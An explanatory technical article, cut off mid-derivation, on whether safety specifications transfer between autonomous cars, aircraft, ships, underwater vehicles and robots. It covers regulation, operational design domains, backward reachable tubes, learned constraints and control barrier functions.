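# Transferring a safety specification between cars, aircraft, ships, underwater vehicles and robots

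## What is a safety specification, and what would it mean to transfer one?

A safety specification for an autonomous machine is the full set of statements about what the machine must not do, the limits within which it may operate, and what it must do when something fails. Engineers write such specifications for driverless cars, aircraft, crewless ships, underwater vehicles and robots, mostly in separate industries under separate regulators. Transferring a specification means taking one written for one of these machines and applying all or part of it to another that moves, senses and fails differently.

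For a car, the requirement "do not hit anything" mostly concerns people, vehicles and kerbs a short distance ahead, and braking is nearly always a good first response. An airliner cannot stop in the air, so it has to keep clear of other aircraft and terrain long before contact is near. The requirement also needs an exception for the runway, because the airliner has to touch it to land. A cargo ship needs a similar exception for the quay it berths against, and because a loaded ship takes so long to slow down, it has to start avoiding a collision while the other vessel is still far off.

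Underwater vehicles pose a different difficulty, because one that inspects a subsea structure has to go close to the thing it must not hit. *Proceedings of the First International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (Ramos, Thieme and colleagues) lists such inspections, along with seafloor mapping, among the jobs of autonomous underwater vehicles. Nobody is aboard, so the likely losses are the vehicle and the structure. A humanoid robot can do almost nothing without contact. It walks by putting its weight on the floor and works by gripping things, perhaps handing them to people, so its version of the requirement has to distinguish a grasp from a blow. The requirement also has to cover the robot losing its balance and falling on someone.

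So the four words are not yet specific enough for an engineer to build to or test. Somebody has to decide, for each machine, which contacts count as hits and how early it has to start avoiding them.

### Five embodiments

Much of the difference is in the embodiment, the physical machine that a controller runs on: its shape, mass, actuators (motors, brakes, rudders), sensors and limits. The rest is in the surroundings, including the people nearby and the authority that has to be satisfied.

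That authority depends on the industry, and sometimes on the country. Cars usually go through type approval, in which an authority approves a design once and the manufacturer then builds to it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU procedure for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, records that UN Regulation No. 185 was adopted in June 2026. The regulation sets uniform provisions for such approvals across the countries that apply it. Australia belongs to the agreement behind the UN regulations but issues no type approvals, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

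WMG, University of Warwick's *Cross-Domain Safety Assurance for Automated Transport Systems* grew out of workshops with regulators and developers from land, air and sea. For aircraft, it names the CAA in Britain, EASA in Europe and the FAA in the United States as the regulators. For ships, it names the class societies, which check whether a vessel is fit for commercial service. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, now also has a code for autonomous ships. Under that code, printed in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session*, the government whose flag the ship flies, or an organisation recognised by that government, issues the safety certificate. The code has been in force voluntarily since 1 July 2026, according to the US Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026).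 A mandatory version should follow in January 2032, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human*.

The ship code covers surface cargo ships, and Regulation No. 185 covers passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and a few light types. Neither covers underwater vehicles or humanoid robots.

| Machine | Speed (order of magnitude) | Ability to stop | Main sensors | Communication link | People aboard or nearby | Who certifies |
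|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Tens of km/h in town, over 100 on motorways | Brakes to a standstill | Cameras, radar, lidar | Mobile network | Passengers; pedestrians and cyclists close by | Type-approval authority, where the country has one |
| Airliner | Hundreds of km/h | Only on the ground | Radar, air-speed sensors, satellite and inertial navigation | Radio and satellite | Often more than a hundred aboard | Aviation regulator (CAA, EASA, FAA) |
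| Cargo ship | Tens of km/h | Slowly, over a long distance | Radar, cameras, satellite positioning | Link to a remote operations centre | Small crew or none; crews of other vessels | Flag state, or a body it recognises |
| Underwater vehicle | A few km/h | Cuts its thrust, then drifts | Sonar, depth and inertial sensors | Slow acoustic link, or none | Nobody aboard; occasionally divers | Outside the road, air and ship regimes above |
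| Humanoid | A few km/h | Stands still, but has to keep balancing | Cameras, joint and balance sensors | Local wireless network | Nobody aboard; people within arm's reach | Outside the road, air and ship regimes above |

The differences in the communication column affect which clauses can transfer. IMO's code requires the connection between a ship and its remote operations centre to keep its capacity through any single failure, and under the code a lost or degraded connection may be a reason to abandon normal operation. Radio travels only a very short distance through seawater, so a submerged vehicle spends much of its time without a connection of that quality. A clause such as "ask the remote operator" is therefore reasonable for the ship but nearly useless for a vehicle working at depth.

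### Hazard, operational design domain, safety case

A hazard is a situation that could lead to harm. The definition in IMO's code includes threats to human life, health, property and the environment. A hazard can arise without any part breaking. Ramos and colleagues describe control software that runs reliably but, outside the conditions its designers planned for, tries to recover when it should stop. This matters for transfer because a controller can run the same code in a new machine and still do the wrong thing there.

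The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of stated conditions, such as place, weather, traffic and speed, in which a system is designed to operate. The term comes from road vehicles. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, adopts it from the engineering society SAE. One example in Standardland's *ODD* is a driverless vehicle that operates only in a defined area, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

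An ODD describes the conditions a system is designed to handle, but not where it will be used. WMG uses a second term, target operational domain, for the conditions the system will meet where an operator deploys it. A vehicle can be safe throughout its ODD but unsafe in a particular city if conditions there go beyond those the designers allowed for.

The term "operational design domain" (ODD) means something different for ships than for cars. IMO's definition counts internal events, such as the failure of a component, as part of the ODD, alongside geography and weather. For cars, BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020) lists mechanical breakdown and departure from the ODD as separate reasons why a trip might have to end early. An engineer could therefore copy "Operate only within the operational design domain" word for word from a car's specification into a ship's and end up with a different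 requirement.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. This definition closely follows BSI's *safety case* (2023), from the road-vehicle vocabulary, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* defines the term very similarly for military systems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

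The closing words of the definition tie every safety case to one use in one environment. WMG therefore splits the case in two. The system safety case is the argument that the machine is safe in its ODD, and it stays the same across deployments. The operational safety case covers one particular part of the world and has to be redone for each deployment. Modifying the system means reassessing the system case too. Moving a specification to another embodiment is about as large a modification as one could make, and it is an open question how much of the old case the new assessment can reuse.

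### The six parts of a specification

A specification is too large and too mixed a thing to transfer or fail to transfer as a whole. It divides fairly naturally into six parts:

1. The harm to prevent. This is the outcome that must not occur, for instance contact with a person or an obstacle, along with the exceptions for contact that the job requires.
2. The region of safe operation. The ODD sets its outer limits. Inside those limits lie the combinations of position, speed and distance from which the machine can still avoid the harm.
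3. The fallback, which is what the machine does when it cannot carry on. BSI's road vocabulary asks for a stable, stopped condition, while IMO's code asks for a "predefined state" and leaves its nature to the particular ship.
4. The rules for meeting others, which settle who gives way and how. People already follow such rules: WMG points to the Highway Code on British roads, the COLREGs at sea and the Standardised European Rules of the Air.
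5. The risk target, or how rare the harm has to be. The UN rules of June 2026 require a driverless vehicle to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. IMO's code aims for the safety expected of a conventional ship.
6. The argument and its evidence, normally in the form of a safety case.

A safety specification can be divided in other ways. WMG's sketch of a certification framework has boxes for operating conditions, behaviour capabilities, test scenarios, behaviour rules and "safe enough". It covers much of the same ground but has no separate box for the fallback. It makes sense to list the fallback separately when the machines range from a car that can park to an aircraft that cannot stop in mid-flight.

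The parts of a safety specification depend on one another. In its guidance on autonomous vehicles, the University of York asks developers to show that the vehicle operates safely within its defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. That argument involves the region, the fallback and the evidence. WMG gives the example of a vehicle whose ODD includes rain. The simulator used to test it has to reproduce what rain does to the sensors, so a change in the second part requires a change in the sixth. Anyone who transfers one part and leaves the others unchanged has to check whether they still fit together.

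Both risk targets in the list are set by comparison with a human-operated version of the same machine. WMG observes that the public has no such baseline for electric vertical take-off aircraft. Humanoids seem to have the same problem, because there is no earlier human-operated humanoid to compare them with.

### Three strengths of transfer

In March 2019, 47 specialists met in Trondheim for the workshop recorded in Ramos and colleagues' proceedings. The organisers had begun to wonder whether the safety problems of autonomous ships were unique to shipping. They asked participants, among other things, which challenges the various autonomous systems share and which apply to only one or a few. The answer depends a good deal on what counts as sharing, which can be read in at least three ways.

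In the strictest sense, a specification transfers if the same text, with the same numbers, gives the same protection in the new machine. The 25 mph limit from Standardland's example would become about 22 knots in a cargo ship's specification, a speed many cargo ships never reach. An airliner could obey it only while taxiing. The words must also keep their meaning, and the two definitions of the ODD show that this can't be assumed.

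A weaker reading keeps the form and replaces the numbers. The requirement might be that at every moment *t* the machine's speed *v* and its distance *d* from the nearest obstacle satisfy

*v*(*t*) ≤ *v*<sub>max</sub> and *d*(*t*) ≥ *d*<sub>min</sub>.

The two inequalities apply to any machine that has a speed and a distance. The values of *v*<sub>max</sub> and *d*<sub>min</sub> have to come from the new machine's brakes, sensors and delays, and tests with the old values provide little evidence about the new machine. WMG proposes this kind of transfer for simulators. Testers in every sector would run the real machine and its virtual copy along the same path and compare the raw sensor outputs, but each sector would set its own threshold for how closely the outputs must match.

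Under the weakest reading, a transfer keeps only the structure of the argument and replaces the content. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) gives an example of such a structure for automated trucks driving between freight hubs. The argument has two claims, that the truck correctly classifies the values of its ODD parameters and that it recognises an exit from the ODD by comparing the permitted conditions with the observed ones. An extension adds the claim that a recognised exit leads to a minimal risk manoeuvre, with evidence attached. The example covers only trucks, but a ship's version is not hard to imagine, with IMO's operational envelope (the ship's stated capabilities and limitations) in place of the truck's ODD, a fallback state in place of the manoeuvre, and sea trials in place of road tests. The three claims would relate to one another in the same way, though possibly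 none of the truck's numbers or test results would remain.

The first reading might let a developer reuse evidence, the second saves the work of finding the right form of requirement, and the third supplies little more than a list of things to prove. A developer can easily establish the third and then talk as though they had established the first.

After more than 200 person-days of discussion, WMG's working parties expected land, air and sea to share the method for deciding what is "safe enough" and the process for turning traffic rules into machine-readable form. They expected the safety thresholds, the detailed ODD vocabulary and the concrete rules to stay separate. In the terms above, they expected transfer at the second and third strengths and hardly any at the first. This forecast rests on practitioners' judgement and covers only transport, not humanoids. The following sections test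 each of the six parts against the three strengths, starting with the region of safe operation.

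## Why does the safe region change when the forbidden outcome does not?

A car driving towards a wall one metre away can stop in time at 1 km/h but not at 100 km/h. The faster car has not yet violated a specification that forbids only touching the wall, but it can no longer avoid doing so. Control engineers therefore work with two sets of states, where a state is everything about the machine at one moment that affects what it can do next, such as its position, heading and speed. The failure set contains the states in which the harm has already happened. The backward reachable tube contains those states and every state from which no control action guarantees avoiding them. The faster car is in the tube but not yet in the failure set.

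The failure set represents the harm to prevent. The safe region must exclude the whole backward reachable tube, which is the set of states from which the machine may be unable to avoid failure. This tube depends on the machine, so the safe region can change even when the failure set stays the same.

### Clearance, control and the value function

Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, give the standard construction. Let *l*(*s*) be the clearance of a state *s*, meaning its distance from the failure set, counted as negative inside the set. The machine moves according to an equation *ds*/*dt* = *f*(*s*, *u*), in which the control *u* (throttle, brake, rudder) has to stay within the limits of the actuators. The value of a state is then

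*V*(*s*) = max<sub>*u*</sub> min<sub>*τ* ≥ 0</sub> *l*(*s*(*τ*)).

For each possible sequence of controls, one takes the smallest clearance the machine would ever have along the way. *V*(*s*) is the largest of those smallest clearances. If it is zero or more, some sequence of controls keeps the machine out of the failure set indefinitely. If it is negative, no sequence does, and the state belongs to the tube:

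Tube = { *s* : *V*(*s*) < 0 }.

*Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) treats wind and currents as the opponent in a game, where the controller maximizes the clearance and the disturbance minimizes it. *V*(*s*) is then the largest clearance the machine can guarantee in the worst case. If the assumed current is stronger, the tube is larger, even for the same vehicle.

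Computing *V* requires first specifying the dynamics, the actuation limits, the constraints and the disturbances, according to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026). Only the constraints describe the failure set. An engineer who fits weaker brakes changes *f* or the limits on *u*, which changes *V* but not *l*.

The failure set is not always independent of the machine. A rock occupies the same water whichever vessel approaches it, but a 300-metre ship can hit it when the ship's centre is still at a distance that would be safe for a small boat. Some constraints also describe the machine itself. Wang and colleagues' running example is a model car on a race track, and its constraints include the edges of the track and a speed between 0.1 and 1.5 m/s. The track constraint could be reused for another vehicle more easily than the speed range.

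*Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (2024) makes practical use of the distinction between the failure set and the safe region. A robot starts with a failure set, a person's comments change that set, and the system uses the robot's dynamics to update the safe region. In transfer between embodiments, the failure set stays the same and the dynamics change instead.

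For a machine heading straight at a wall that it can avoid only by braking, the value function has a simple form. Let *d* be the distance to the wall, *v* the speed, *t* the delay before the brakes act and *b* the deceleration. The best plan is to brake at once, so

*V*(*d*, *v*) = *d* − (*v*·*t* + *v*²/(2*b*)).

The failure set is *d* < 0 for every machine. The tube is every state in which *d* is less than the stopping distance, so its boundary depends on *v*, *t* and *b*.

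### Stopping distances and turning circles

A car at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) with a delay of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 7 m/s² travels 13.9 m before the brakes act and 55.1 m while braking, about 69 m in all. These inputs are close to the regulatory minimum. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 13-H* (2023), the braking rules for passenger cars, limits stopping distance to 0.1*v* + 0.0060*v*² metres, with *v* in km/h, as quoted in a UK paper of May 2026 on GlobalAutoRegs. This formula gives 70 m at 100 km/h and is equivalent to a delay of 0.36 s and a deceleration of 6.43 m/s².

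On ice, with an assumed deceleration of 1 m/s², the same car needs about 400 m to stop. If its sensors detect an obstacle at an assumed 200 m, it has to stay below about 70 km/h to stop in time. The tube can therefore change considerably for the same machine, which is one reason an operational design domain has to include the weather.

For ships, IMO's *Standards for ship manoeuvrability* limit the distance travelled in an emergency stop to 15 ship lengths. A national authority may relax this for very large ships, but never beyond 20. The test starts near normal full speed, with the ship fully loaded in calm, deep water, and ends when the engine, running full astern, has brought the ship to rest. IMO's *Explanatory Notes to the Standards for Ship Manoeuvrability* (2002) give a formula for the distance *S* in ship lengths:

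*S* = *A* ln(1 + *B*) + *C*.

The ship's formula contains a logarithm because water resistance falls as the ship slows. A ship of mass *m* decelerates under a constant astern thrust *T* and a hull resistance *kv*². Solving *m* *dv*/*dt* = −(*T* + *kv*²) gives a stopping distance of (*m*/2*k*) ln(1 + *kv*²/*T*). *A* is therefore the ship's mass relative to its resistance, and *B* is the initial resistance relative to the thrust. *C* covers the time the engine takes to reverse. When *B* is small, the logarithmic term reduces to *v*²/(2*b*) with *b* = *T*/*m*, so the car's formula is a special case.

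IMO calculates the stopping distance of a 300-metre tanker with a steam turbine, travelling at 15 knots. With *A* = 16, *B* = 1.5 and *C* = 0.8, the tanker stops in 15.5 lengths, or about 4,650 m. After the engine has reversed, its average deceleration is roughly 0.007 m/s², a thousandth of the car's. The case is unfavourable because a steam turbine may deliver only 40% of its power astern. A diesel delivers about 85%, and a diesel tanker of the same size would stop in 2,340 to 3,600 m, using the typical values in IMO's notes. A 200-metre diesel cargo ship would need 720 to 1,340 m.

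A ship can also turn, and the value function reflects the best available manoeuvre. IMO's standard limits a ship's advance, the distance it travels along its old course before its heading has changed by 90°, to 4.5 ship lengths. For the tanker that is 1,350 m, well under a third of the steam ship's stopping distance. In open water the tube ahead of the tanker is therefore much shorter than it would be if the tanker could only stop. In a narrow channel the tanker has no room to turn, so the tube is longer.

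Radar range matters too, because a ship that detects an obstacle late may already be in the tube. IMO's *Performance Standards for Radar Equipment* (1981) required a radar to show a 5,000-ton ship at 7 nautical miles and a 10-metre boat at 3. IMO's *Adoption of the Revised Performance Standards for Radar Equipment* (2004) replaced these requirements and gives 2 nautical miles (3.7 km) for a typical channel marker on X-band radar in clutter-free conditions. The diesel tanker can just about stop within that distance and the steam tanker cannot, but both can turn away in time.

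Suppose an underwater vehicle travels at 1.5 m/s and, after a 2 s delay, decelerates at 0.1 m/s². It stops in about 14 m, well within an assumed sonar range of 50 m. That stopping distance is too long if the vehicle must inspect a structure from 3 m away, where the formula limits its head-on speed to 0.6 m/s. The formula also uses speed through the water, so after the vehicle stops relative to the water, a current still carries it towards or away from the structure.

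A fixed-wing aircraft has no stopping distance. In a level turn at bank angle *φ* its radius is

*R* = *v*²/(*g* tan *φ*),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For an airliner at an assumed 230 m/s and 25° of bank, *R* is about 11.6 km. To turn away from something very wide, such as a mountain range, it needs at least that much space ahead, plus whatever it covers while rolling into the turn. An obstacle that it can pass with a sideways shift of *w* requires less, namely √(2*Rw* − *w*²), or about 4.7 km for a shift of 1 km. A small fixed-wing drone at 20 m/s and 30° of bank turns within 71 m, which is almost the car's stopping distance, so the word "aircraft" alone says little about the size of the tube.

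The aircraft also has to remain safe after the turn. Wang and colleagues define a set as safe if the machine can stay inside it for all future time. A car can do this by standing still in a safe place. An airliner needs airspace to keep flying in, and a level circle at cruise speed is 23 km across.

| Machine and manoeuvre | Distance needed | Sensor range | Share of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car braking from 100 km/h | 69 m | 200 m (assumed) | 35% |
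| 300 m steam tanker stopping from 15 knots | 4,650 m | 3,700 m (channel marker, X-band radar) | 126% |
| Same tanker turning, at IMO's limit | 1,350 m | 3,700 m (as above) | 36% |
| Underwater vehicle stopping from 1.5 m/s | 14 m | 50 m (assumed) | 29% |
| Airliner turning at 230 m/s | 11,600 m | 37,000 m (assumed) | 31% |

The distances differ by a factor of about 800. Only the car and the underwater vehicle share a formula, so they are the only pair for which replacing the numbers is enough to transfer the requirement. Water resistance changes the formula for the tanker, and the aircraft needs a different manoeuvre. The definition of *V* still applies to every row, but someone has to supply a new *f* and recompute the tube.

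### What safe demonstrations reveal

All of this assumes that somebody can write down the failure set, which is often hard. "Avoid terrain that would flip the vehicle over" is a clear enough instruction, but few people could turn it into a formula. Inverse constraint learning tries to infer the constraint from demonstrations instead. The learner receives examples of safe behaviour and the demonstrator's goal, then looks for a constraint that would explain why the demonstrator didn't take a more rewarding route.

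Researchers hoped that constraints learned in this way would carry over to new conditions. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) learned a constraint from the behaviour of a simulated four-legged robot that had to stay on one side of a line. The constraint also worked for a copy of the robot with two disabled legs and for a simple point-shaped robot. For the point robot, the constraint was trained on position alone, because the rest of the four-legged robot's state had no counterpart. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) also aimed to learn constraints that a robot could reuse when handling objects with new dynamic properties.

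Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that methods for learning constraints from demonstrations recover the backward reachable tube, which depends on the dynamics of the machine that gave the demonstrations.

The proof starts from a lemma that an expert who must avoid the failure set and an expert who must avoid the whole tube have exactly the same best policies (rules for choosing actions). Any policy that enters the tube ends up in the failure set, so a policy that avoids the failure set also avoids the tube. A policy that avoids the tube also avoids the failure set, because the failure set lies inside the tube. Nobody watching the experts can therefore tell which set they were avoiding.

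The theorem then follows an idealised learner through one round of training:

1. The learner starts with no constraint. It maximises the reward plus an entropy term, which favours varied behaviour, so it visits every state with some probability *ρ*<sub>L</sub>(*s*) > 0.
2. The expert maximises the same quantity while obeying the true constraint. Its probability *ρ*<sub>E</sub>(*s*) is zero everywhere in the tube and positive everywhere else.
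3. A classifier learns to tell the learner's states from the expert's. The best possible classifier is *c*(*s*) = log(*ρ*<sub>L</sub>(*s*)/*ρ*<sub>E</sub>(*s*)).
4. Inside the tube the denominator is zero and *c* is infinite. Outside the tube *c* is finite. The states with infinite cost are exactly the tube.

This needs a perfect optimiser and an expert who visits every part of the safe region. Demonstrations of several tasks under the same constraint make the second condition easier to approach, since together they cover more states. Gaps in coverage have a predictable effect, because the classifier cannot distinguish a safe state that no expert visited from a doomed one. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) use the theorem to train a safety filter, which replaces unsafe actions, for a machine whose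 dynamics and demonstrations they already have. They note that the learned unsafe set can be too large if the expert deviates from the reference controller they assume.

Qadri and colleagues tested how close an imperfect learner gets, using a simulated car-like robot whose state is its position and heading. The robot moves forward at a nominal speed of 0.6 and must reach a goal without entering a circle of radius 1. In the agile version, the controller can change the forward speed by up to 1.5 in either direction and turn at up to 1.5. Both limits are 0.7 in the less agile version. A disturbance can push either version at up to 0.6 along each axis.

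These settings largely explain why the tubes differ. When the agile robot faces the circle, it can back away at 0.9, faster than a head-on disturbance can push it in. The less agile robot can back away at only 0.1, so the same disturbance pushes it into the circle unless it turns aside in time.

For each version, the researchers trained experts that knew where the obstacle was and collected about 200 demonstrations with varied starts and goals. They trained a small neural network to infer the constraint from these demonstrations, and separately computed the true tube on a 200×200×200 grid. The less agile robot had the larger true tube, and in the plots the learned constraints resemble the true tubes.

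They also report accuracy, precision, recall and F1 (a combination of precision and recall), averaged over three random seeds. According to the caption, however, these scores are measured against the true failure set, so the evidence for a match with the tube itself comes mainly from the plots. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to sparse coverage of tasks, since each additional task required training another full policy.

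The agile robot's tube nearly coincides with its failure set. Qadri and colleagues note that earlier research often used agile systems, so the methods seemed to recover the failure set in general. The four-legged robot's success fits this explanation, though nobody has computed its tube.

The test was fairly easy because speed is one of the simulated robot's controls, so the robot lacks the momentum that makes the tanker's tube so long. The theorem allows for momentum, but the experiment doesn't show how well 200 demonstrations would trace the edge of a tube that depends strongly on speed.

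### The direction of transfer matters

Qadri and colleagues then consider what happens when a constraint learned on one machine goes into another. They argue these cases mathematically and do not simulate them. The machines share a state space and an equation of motion and differ only in control authority, so their tubes nest:

failure set = tube of a very agile machine ⊂ tube of a moderate one ⊂ tube of a sluggish one.

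Suppose two cars travelling at 100 km/h are identical except that one brakes at 7 m/s² and the other at 3.5 m/s². With the same half-second delay, they need 69 m and 124 m to stop. If the car with better brakes uses the constraint learned on the other, it has to keep 55 m of extra distance for no benefit. This is overcautious but safe, provided the car can still do its job. Qadri and colleagues point out that the transferred constraint may leave no feasible policy. For example, a harbour tug could hardly work if it had to keep as far from everything as a loaded tanker does.

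In the opposite direction, from an agile machine to a sluggish one, the outcome depends on how the sluggish machine uses the constraint. Suppose the first machine is so agile that its tube equals the failure set. If the sluggish machine plans ahead with its own dynamics, it will avoid permitted states that lead inevitably to forbidden ones. By the lemma, its policy will be the same as if it had started from its own tube, so the transferred constraint does no harm.

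An instant check, by contrast, looks only at whether the present state is forbidden, and intervenes if it is. Suppose the constraint from the car that needs 69 m to stop is used in the car that needs 124 m, and that second car approaches an obstacle at 100 km/h. At 100 m the check does not intervene, but even if the car begins its emergency stop then, it hits the obstacle at about 47 km/h. Qadri and colleagues do not discuss this use, so the danger is an inference from the nesting of the tubes. Planning over too short a horizon should fail in a similar way. The steam tanker takes over 20 minutes to stop under IMO's assumptions, so a planner that looks one minute ahead would accept states from which the ship can no longer avoid the forbidden outcome.

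One of their conclusions looks too strong. They expect a constraint learned from a moderately agile machine to make a sluggish one overcautious even when it plans ahead, because it has to avoid the moderate machine's tube as well as the failure set. But the moderate machine's tube lies entirely within the sluggish machine's tube, and a sluggish machine that starts outside its own tube can stay outside it. Avoiding the smaller tube should therefore require no extra caution. The sluggish machine would be overcautious if the learned constraint were too large, or if the tubes did not nest.

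Tubes from different sectors often do not nest, meaning that neither contains the other. The tanker avoids an obstacle sooner by turning than by stopping, while a machine with strong brakes and a wide turning circle avoids it sooner by stopping, so each could be safe in states where the other cannot avoid a collision. A car and an aircraft do not share a state space, since altitude and bank angle do not apply to the car. The simple rule about agile and sluggish machines applies within a family of similar vehicles and may not hold beyond it.

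### Combining constraints from several machines

If every learned constraint mixes the failure set with one machine's dynamics, a learner might be able to separate the two by using several machines. Qadri and colleagues propose collecting demonstrations under a variety of dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and taking the minimum of the results. A state is then forbidden only if every machine's constraint forbids it, so the combined set is the intersection of the tubes. This intersection always contains the failure set and, with enough variety in the dynamics, should approximate it. A new machine would then compute its own tube from the intersection. The paper leaves testing this method to future work.

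When the tubes are nested, their intersection is the smallest tube, so adding ten sluggish ships to one agile boat would not change it. Machines that are agile in different ways would help more. Errors also accumulate, because a dangerous state drops out of the intersection if any one learned constraint misses it. If five constraints each missed 2% of the failure set independently, the intersection would miss almost 10%.

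There are other ways to separate the dynamics from the constraint. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning the constraint on features that do not depend on the machine's dynamics, which is roughly what training on position alone did for the point robot. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) fits an explicit model of the dynamics to the demonstrations, uses it to infer the constraint, and analyses how errors in the model distort the result. *Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the structure of another robot's safety filter to infer the constraint from that robot's actions, and tries the method on four-legged robots.

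The closest evidence for learning from several machines is about rewards. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives conditions under which a learned reward transfers to any dynamics. These conditions require at least two experts whose dynamics differ sufficiently, because a reward learned from a single expert transfers only to small changes in dynamics. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner chose the dynamics for each new demonstration and needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods it was compared against.

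These results make the proposed remedy more plausible, and they suggest choosing machines that differ widely from one another. But Villin and colleagues bound the expected loss of reward, and a safety constraint has to give stronger protection than a small expected loss. A learned constraint can be right about nearly every state and still let a machine enter one of the few states from which it cannot recover.

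## Can a proof of safety be carried from one machine to another?

A constraint learned from demonstrations comes without a proof of safety. But engineers who have equations of motion for two machines can try to prove that one of them, usually a simplified model, can stay safe, and then work out what the proof implies for the other. *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems* (Bousias, Stamouli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general method for this, which certifies the model with a control barrier function and uses a simulation function to measure how closely the real machine's motion matches the model's.

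### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a function *h* of the machine's state whose non-negative region the controller can always remain inside. The definition in Molnar and Ames (2023), *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs via Reduced Order Models*, comes down to one inequality. At every state *x* with *h*(*x*) ≥ 0, at least one input *u* that the actuators can deliver must satisfy

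*dh*/*dt* ≥ −*α*(*h*(*x*)),

where *α* is an increasing function with *α*(0) = 0. At the edge of the safe set *h* is zero, so the right-hand side is zero too, and an input that satisfies the inequality cannot let *h* fall any further. Deeper inside, *h* may fall, but only at a limited rate. If *α*(*h*) = *γh*, then *h* at time *t* is at least *h*(0)*e*<sup>−*γt*</sup>, which approaches zero without crossing it. The controller also has to respond to the state smoothly enough for the equations of motion to have a unique solution.

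For a car heading towards a wall at speed *v*, with distance *d* left and maximum braking *b*, the function *h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*) is a barrier function. Its rate of change under an acceleration *a* is −*v*(1 + *a*/*b*), which is zero at full braking, so some input always satisfies the inequality. The distance *d* alone is not a barrier function, because it shrinks at the speed *v* whatever the brakes do at that instant. The region where *h* ≥ 0 is everything outside the backward reachable tube of a car whose brakes act without delay.

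A safety filter can take the input that the ordinary controller proposes and find the nearest one that satisfies the inequality. For most vehicle models the inequality is linear in *u*, so this is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve while the machine moves.

*Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) cites 2004 work by Prajna and Jadbabaie on barrier certificates, which apply to systems whose behaviour is already fixed. Control barrier functions extend the idea to choosing the system's input. Finding the barrier function, *h*, is the hard part, and *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) calls this step the bottleneck. Being able to reuse one system's barrier function for another would therefore save a lot of work.

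### Simulation functions and simplified models

Engineers often look for *h* on a simplified model, for instance a drone reduced to a point that can accelerate in any direction. They then need to know how far the real drone can stray from the point. A simulation function *V*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>) takes the state of the model and the state of the machine and returns a non-negative number. It has to meet two conditions:

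1. When *V* is small, the outputs of the two systems, such as their positions, are close together.
2. There is an interface, a rule that translates one system's inputs into the other's, under which *dV*/*dt* ≤ −*α*<sub>*V*</sub>(*V*). Any mismatch then shrinks.

Rungger and Zamani (2015), in *Compositional Construction of Approximate Abstractions of Interconnected Control Systems*, call such functions Lyapunov-like, after the energy-like quantities that engineers use to prove that a system settles down. Girard and Pappas (2008), in *Approximate hierarchies of linear control systems*, showed how to characterise them for linear systems that a controller can stabilise. Their interface converts the model's inputs into inputs for the machine. Kurtz, Wensing and Lin (2020) note in *Robust Approximate Simulation for Hierarchical Control of Linear Systems under Disturbances* that the standard framework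 leaves out external disturbances. A ship in wind and current therefore needs a more robust version.

Cohen, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety-Critical Controller Synthesis with Reduced-Order Models*, put the two tools together. Their barrier for the full machine is

*B*(*x*) = *h*(*π*(*x*)) − *V*(*x*)/*μ*,

where *π* picks out the part of the state that the model describes and *μ* is a positive constant. Here *V* bounds the gap between the velocity that the model's safe controller commands and the velocity the machine actually has. The proof requires the machine to close that gap faster than the barrier lets it approach the edge of the safe set.

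In a simulation, a drone was treated as a point whose velocity a controller could set directly. The drone violated the safety constraint with *α*(*h*) = 2*h*, but not with *h* or 0.5*h*. In a hardware test of the method, a hopping robot called ARCHER followed joystick commands among obstacles with *α*(*h*) = 0.4*h*, and *h* stayed positive throughout.

### The transferred barrier, step by step

Bousias and colleagues start with a barrier function *b*<sub>1</sub> for the model and want one for the machine. The construction runs as follows:

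1. For each machine state *x*<sub>2</sub>, find the model state Π(*x*<sub>2</sub>) that matches it best, meaning the one that makes *V* smallest.
2. Evaluate *b*<sub>1</sub> at that model state and subtract a margin: *b*<sub>2</sub>(*x*<sub>2</sub>) = *b*<sub>1</sub>(Π(*x*<sub>2</sub>)) − *φ*(*V*). The function *φ* is zero at zero and increases, so the safe set shrinks more where the match is worse.
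3. Work out how fast *b*<sub>2</sub> changes. One term comes from the model's own barrier and another from the decay of *V*. A third is left over because Π(*x*<sub>2</sub>) may not move quite as the model would, and the method assumes that this term is no larger than some function *r*(*V*).
4. Choose *φ* so that the decay of *V* pays for the rest. For every mismatch *s* ≥ 0, this requires

*φ*′(*s*) *α*<sub>*V*</sub>(*s*) ≥ *α*<sub>*b*</sub>(*φ*(*s*)) + *r*(*s*),

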